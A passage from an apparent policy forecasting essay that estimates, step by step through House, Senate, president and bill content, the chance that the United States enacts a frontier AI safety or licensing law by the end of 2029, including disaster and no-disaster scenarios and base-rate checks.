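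**President.** The central estimate of the probability that Trump would sign the bill is 60%, mainly because a bill that has won four Republican senators has probably already been negotiated with the White House. Basu describes Trump as having no interest in hand-wringing over the risks of AI, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that senior officials in his administration had considered a mandatory scheme like the Food and Drug Administration's. The estimate would fall to 40% if Trump came to see AI safety as the Democrats' campaign issue, and rise to 75% if he wanted a national rule badly enough to make concessions for it. The next president will probably be easier to persuade, with estimates ranging from 60% for one who campaigned against regulation to 95% for one who campaigned for it.

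**Survival on the broad reading.** All three December bills contain a blocking power. The bipartisan July version of FRONTIER also contained one, though only for an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. But sponsors often give up the most disputed provision to save the rest of a bill. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

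Congress could also copy weaker proposals, such as the Great American AI Act draft and OpenAI's June 2026 framework, neither of which would let the government block a model's release. These examples support a central estimate of 50%. The low estimate of 30% assumes that Congress follows the states, and the high estimate of 70% assumes that Republicans accept a blocking power in exchange for preemption of state laws. The estimates for 2029 are slightly higher because Trump's objections will no longer matter.

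**Survival on the strict reading.** No Republican has backed the MONITOR Act, the current licensing bill, although Josh Hawley called for licensing in a 2023 framework with Blumenthal. Licensing also carries more legal risk than an emergency order and is easy for opponents to attack. A frontier law that passes in the first window therefore probably has only a 10% chance of including it. The low estimate of 3% assumes that Republicans reject licensing in any form, and the high estimate of 25% assumes that Congress settles on a narrow licence for the few most capable models. A president who favoured licensing could raise that chance in 2029, but the bill would still need some Republican votes in the Senate unless Democrats abolished the 60-vote rule.

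### Multiplying the steps

With the central inputs, the chance that some frontier safety law passes in the first window is 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 22.5%. Half of those laws would satisfy the broad reading:

P1 = 0.225 × 0.50 = 11.25%

For the rest of 2029, assuming that no qualifying law has passed earlier:

P2 = 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.55 = 8.9%

Adding the two would be slightly wrong, because the second window matters only if the first one fails. The correct formula is:

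P = P1 + (1 − P1) × P2 = 0.1125 + 0.8875 × 0.0891 = 19.2%

The same method gives the other results.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad, 2027 to 20 January 2029** | 2.2% | 11.3% | 33.1% |
| **Broad, rest of 2029** | 1.3% | 8.9% | 30.1% |
| **Broad, combined** | 3.4% | 19.2% | 53.2% |
| **Strict, 2027 to 20 January 2029** | 0.2% | 2.3% | 11.8% |
| **Strict, rest of 2029** | 0.2% | 2.4% | 12.0% |
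| **Strict, combined** | 0.4% | 4.6% | 22.4% |

The low and high columns span a wider range than is realistic, because they assume that every judgement is wrong in the same direction. The low column, for example, assumes a reluctant House, a divided Senate, a hostile president and timid negotiators in both windows.

### A future with a disaster and one without

The central result of 19% is too low for a different reason. It uses an average chance for each step and treats the steps as independent, but a disaster would make success more likely at every step. If an AI model helped kill hundreds of people, the House would act faster, more Republican senators would vote yes, the president would find a veto harder to defend, and negotiators would be less willing to drop the blocking power.

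Suppose there is a 25% chance of a major AI disaster by the middle of 2028. A major disaster is one that kills at least 50 people or does more than $10 billion of damage, and in which AI's role is clear to the public. A disaster after that date falls under the scenario with no major disaster by mid-2028, whose inputs for 2029 allow for it.

The 25% is also a judgement, and probably the least certain one. The incidents of 2026 did little direct damage, and companies can hold back their riskiest models. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic has pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. Other companies do not have to be as cautious. VandeHei and Allen also report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely.

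| Step | Disaster, to 20 January 2029 | No disaster, to 20 January 2029 | Disaster, rest of 2029 | No disaster, rest of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House passes a bill | 90% | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Senate passes it | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| It becomes law | 75% | 55% | 95% | 75% |
| Both powers survive (broad) | 80% | 40% | 85% | 45% |
| It is a licensing law (strict) | 25% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| **Result, broad** | **43.2%** | **6.2%** | **29.1%** | **5.4%** |
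| **Result, strict** | **13.5%** | **0.8%** | **10.3%** | **1.2%** |

None of the inputs in the disaster columns reaches 100%, because even a disaster might not lead to such a law. The Senate might fail to agree, or the president might prefer to act alone under existing powers. Congress might also pass only a shutdown power, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, without requiring testing.

Combining the two windows gives a 59.7% chance of a law on the broad reading if there is a disaster, and 11.2% if there is not. Weighting these by the chance of each future gives the final estimate:

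0.25 × 59.7% + 0.75 × 11.2% = 23.3%

On the strict reading the chances are 22.4% and 2.0%, which gives 7.1%.

With a 25% chance of a disaster, each pair of inputs averages to the central input in the earlier table, so the inputs are no more optimistic than before. For the Senate in the first window, for example, 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. The estimate rises from 19% to 23% only because the favourable conditions now occur together. The strict figure rises by about half, from 4.6% to 7.1%, because nearly four-fifths of it comes from cases in which a disaster occurs.

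### A check against a constant yearly rate

A much cruder method ignores Congress and assumes that such a law has the same chance of passing every year. At 10% a year, the chance that it passes within 37 months is 1 − 0.9^(37/12), or about 28%. The estimate of 23% corresponds to a little over 8% a year.

The history of approval laws shows whether such rates are plausible. The five laws in the table took about 21 years of trying in all, or 4.2 years each. That is a rate of 24% a year, which would give a 57% chance over 37 months. But this rate counts only successful campaigns. Adding the 64 years since Kennedy's request on cosmetics lowers it to five laws in 85 years, or 6% a year, and the chance over 37 months to 17%. Including other failed campaigns would lower it further. The estimate falls between 17% and 57%, fairly close to 17%.

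A constant rate is unrealistic for AI legislation. The chance of a law passing will be concentrated around a few dates, such as the passage of the defence acts in December 2027 and December 2028, and it could jump within a week of a disaster.

### Which input matters most

The broad estimate depends most on the chance of a disaster. Lowering that chance from 25% to 10% reduces the estimate to 16%, and raising it to 50% increases the estimate to 35%. The strict estimate ranges from 4% to 12%.

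Of the steps in Washington, the Senate affects the estimate slightly more than the others. Changing its inputs from low to high moves the broad result from 11% to 27%, with all other inputs at their central values and no split between futures. The same change moves the result from 12% to 26% for the survival of both powers, from 14% to 25% for the House, and from 14% to 23% for the president. The president's range will seem too narrow to someone who thinks Trump would certainly veto any such bill. If a law had no chance of passing before January 2029, the unsplit result would be 8.9%, all of it from the second window.

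The estimate under the strict reading depends far more on the survival step, which is the share of enacted frontier AI laws that are licensing laws. The unsplit result is about 1.5% if that share is 3% to 5%, and about 10% if it is 25% to 30%.

These tests also suggest a more useful range for the broad estimate than the extreme columns do. The estimate is about 10% if the chance of disaster is 10% and the Senate's inputs are at their low values, and a little over 40% if the chance of disaster is 50% and the Senate is cooperative.

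A weak law passed in 2027 or 2028 could make a stronger one less likely, especially if it had already given the companies preemption. It could also make a stronger one more likely by creating a testing programme that Congress could strengthen with a single amendment. The inputs for 2029 are based on the assumption that these effects roughly cancel out. They may not, and changing the inputs does not reveal this weakness in the calculation.

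### A law in force before 2030

The chance that the law's main duties take effect by the end of 2029 is much lower, about 8.5% on the broad reading and a little over 2% on the strict one.

To take effect before 2030, a law with the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would have to pass by about the end of June 2028. Suppose that half of the qualifying laws from the first window pass early enough or have a short enough delay. Congress might well shorten the delay after a disaster, but many bills pass only in the last weeks of a Congress, and a law passed in December 2028 would need a shorter delay to take effect in time. Suppose also that one in ten qualifying laws passed in 2029 takes effect that year.

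The broad estimate of 23.3% consists of 15.4 percentage points from the first window and 7.9 from the second. Half of the first (7.7) plus a tenth of the second (0.8) is 8.5%. The same shares give 2.3% for the strict estimate. These shares may be too high for licensing, because a regulator has to be ready to approve models before it can ban companies from releasing them without approval.

A law counts toward these figures only if compulsory evaluations have started; a power to issue emergency orders is not enough. The figures leave out the chance that a court suspends the law before 2030. Including it would lower the strict figure more than the broad one.
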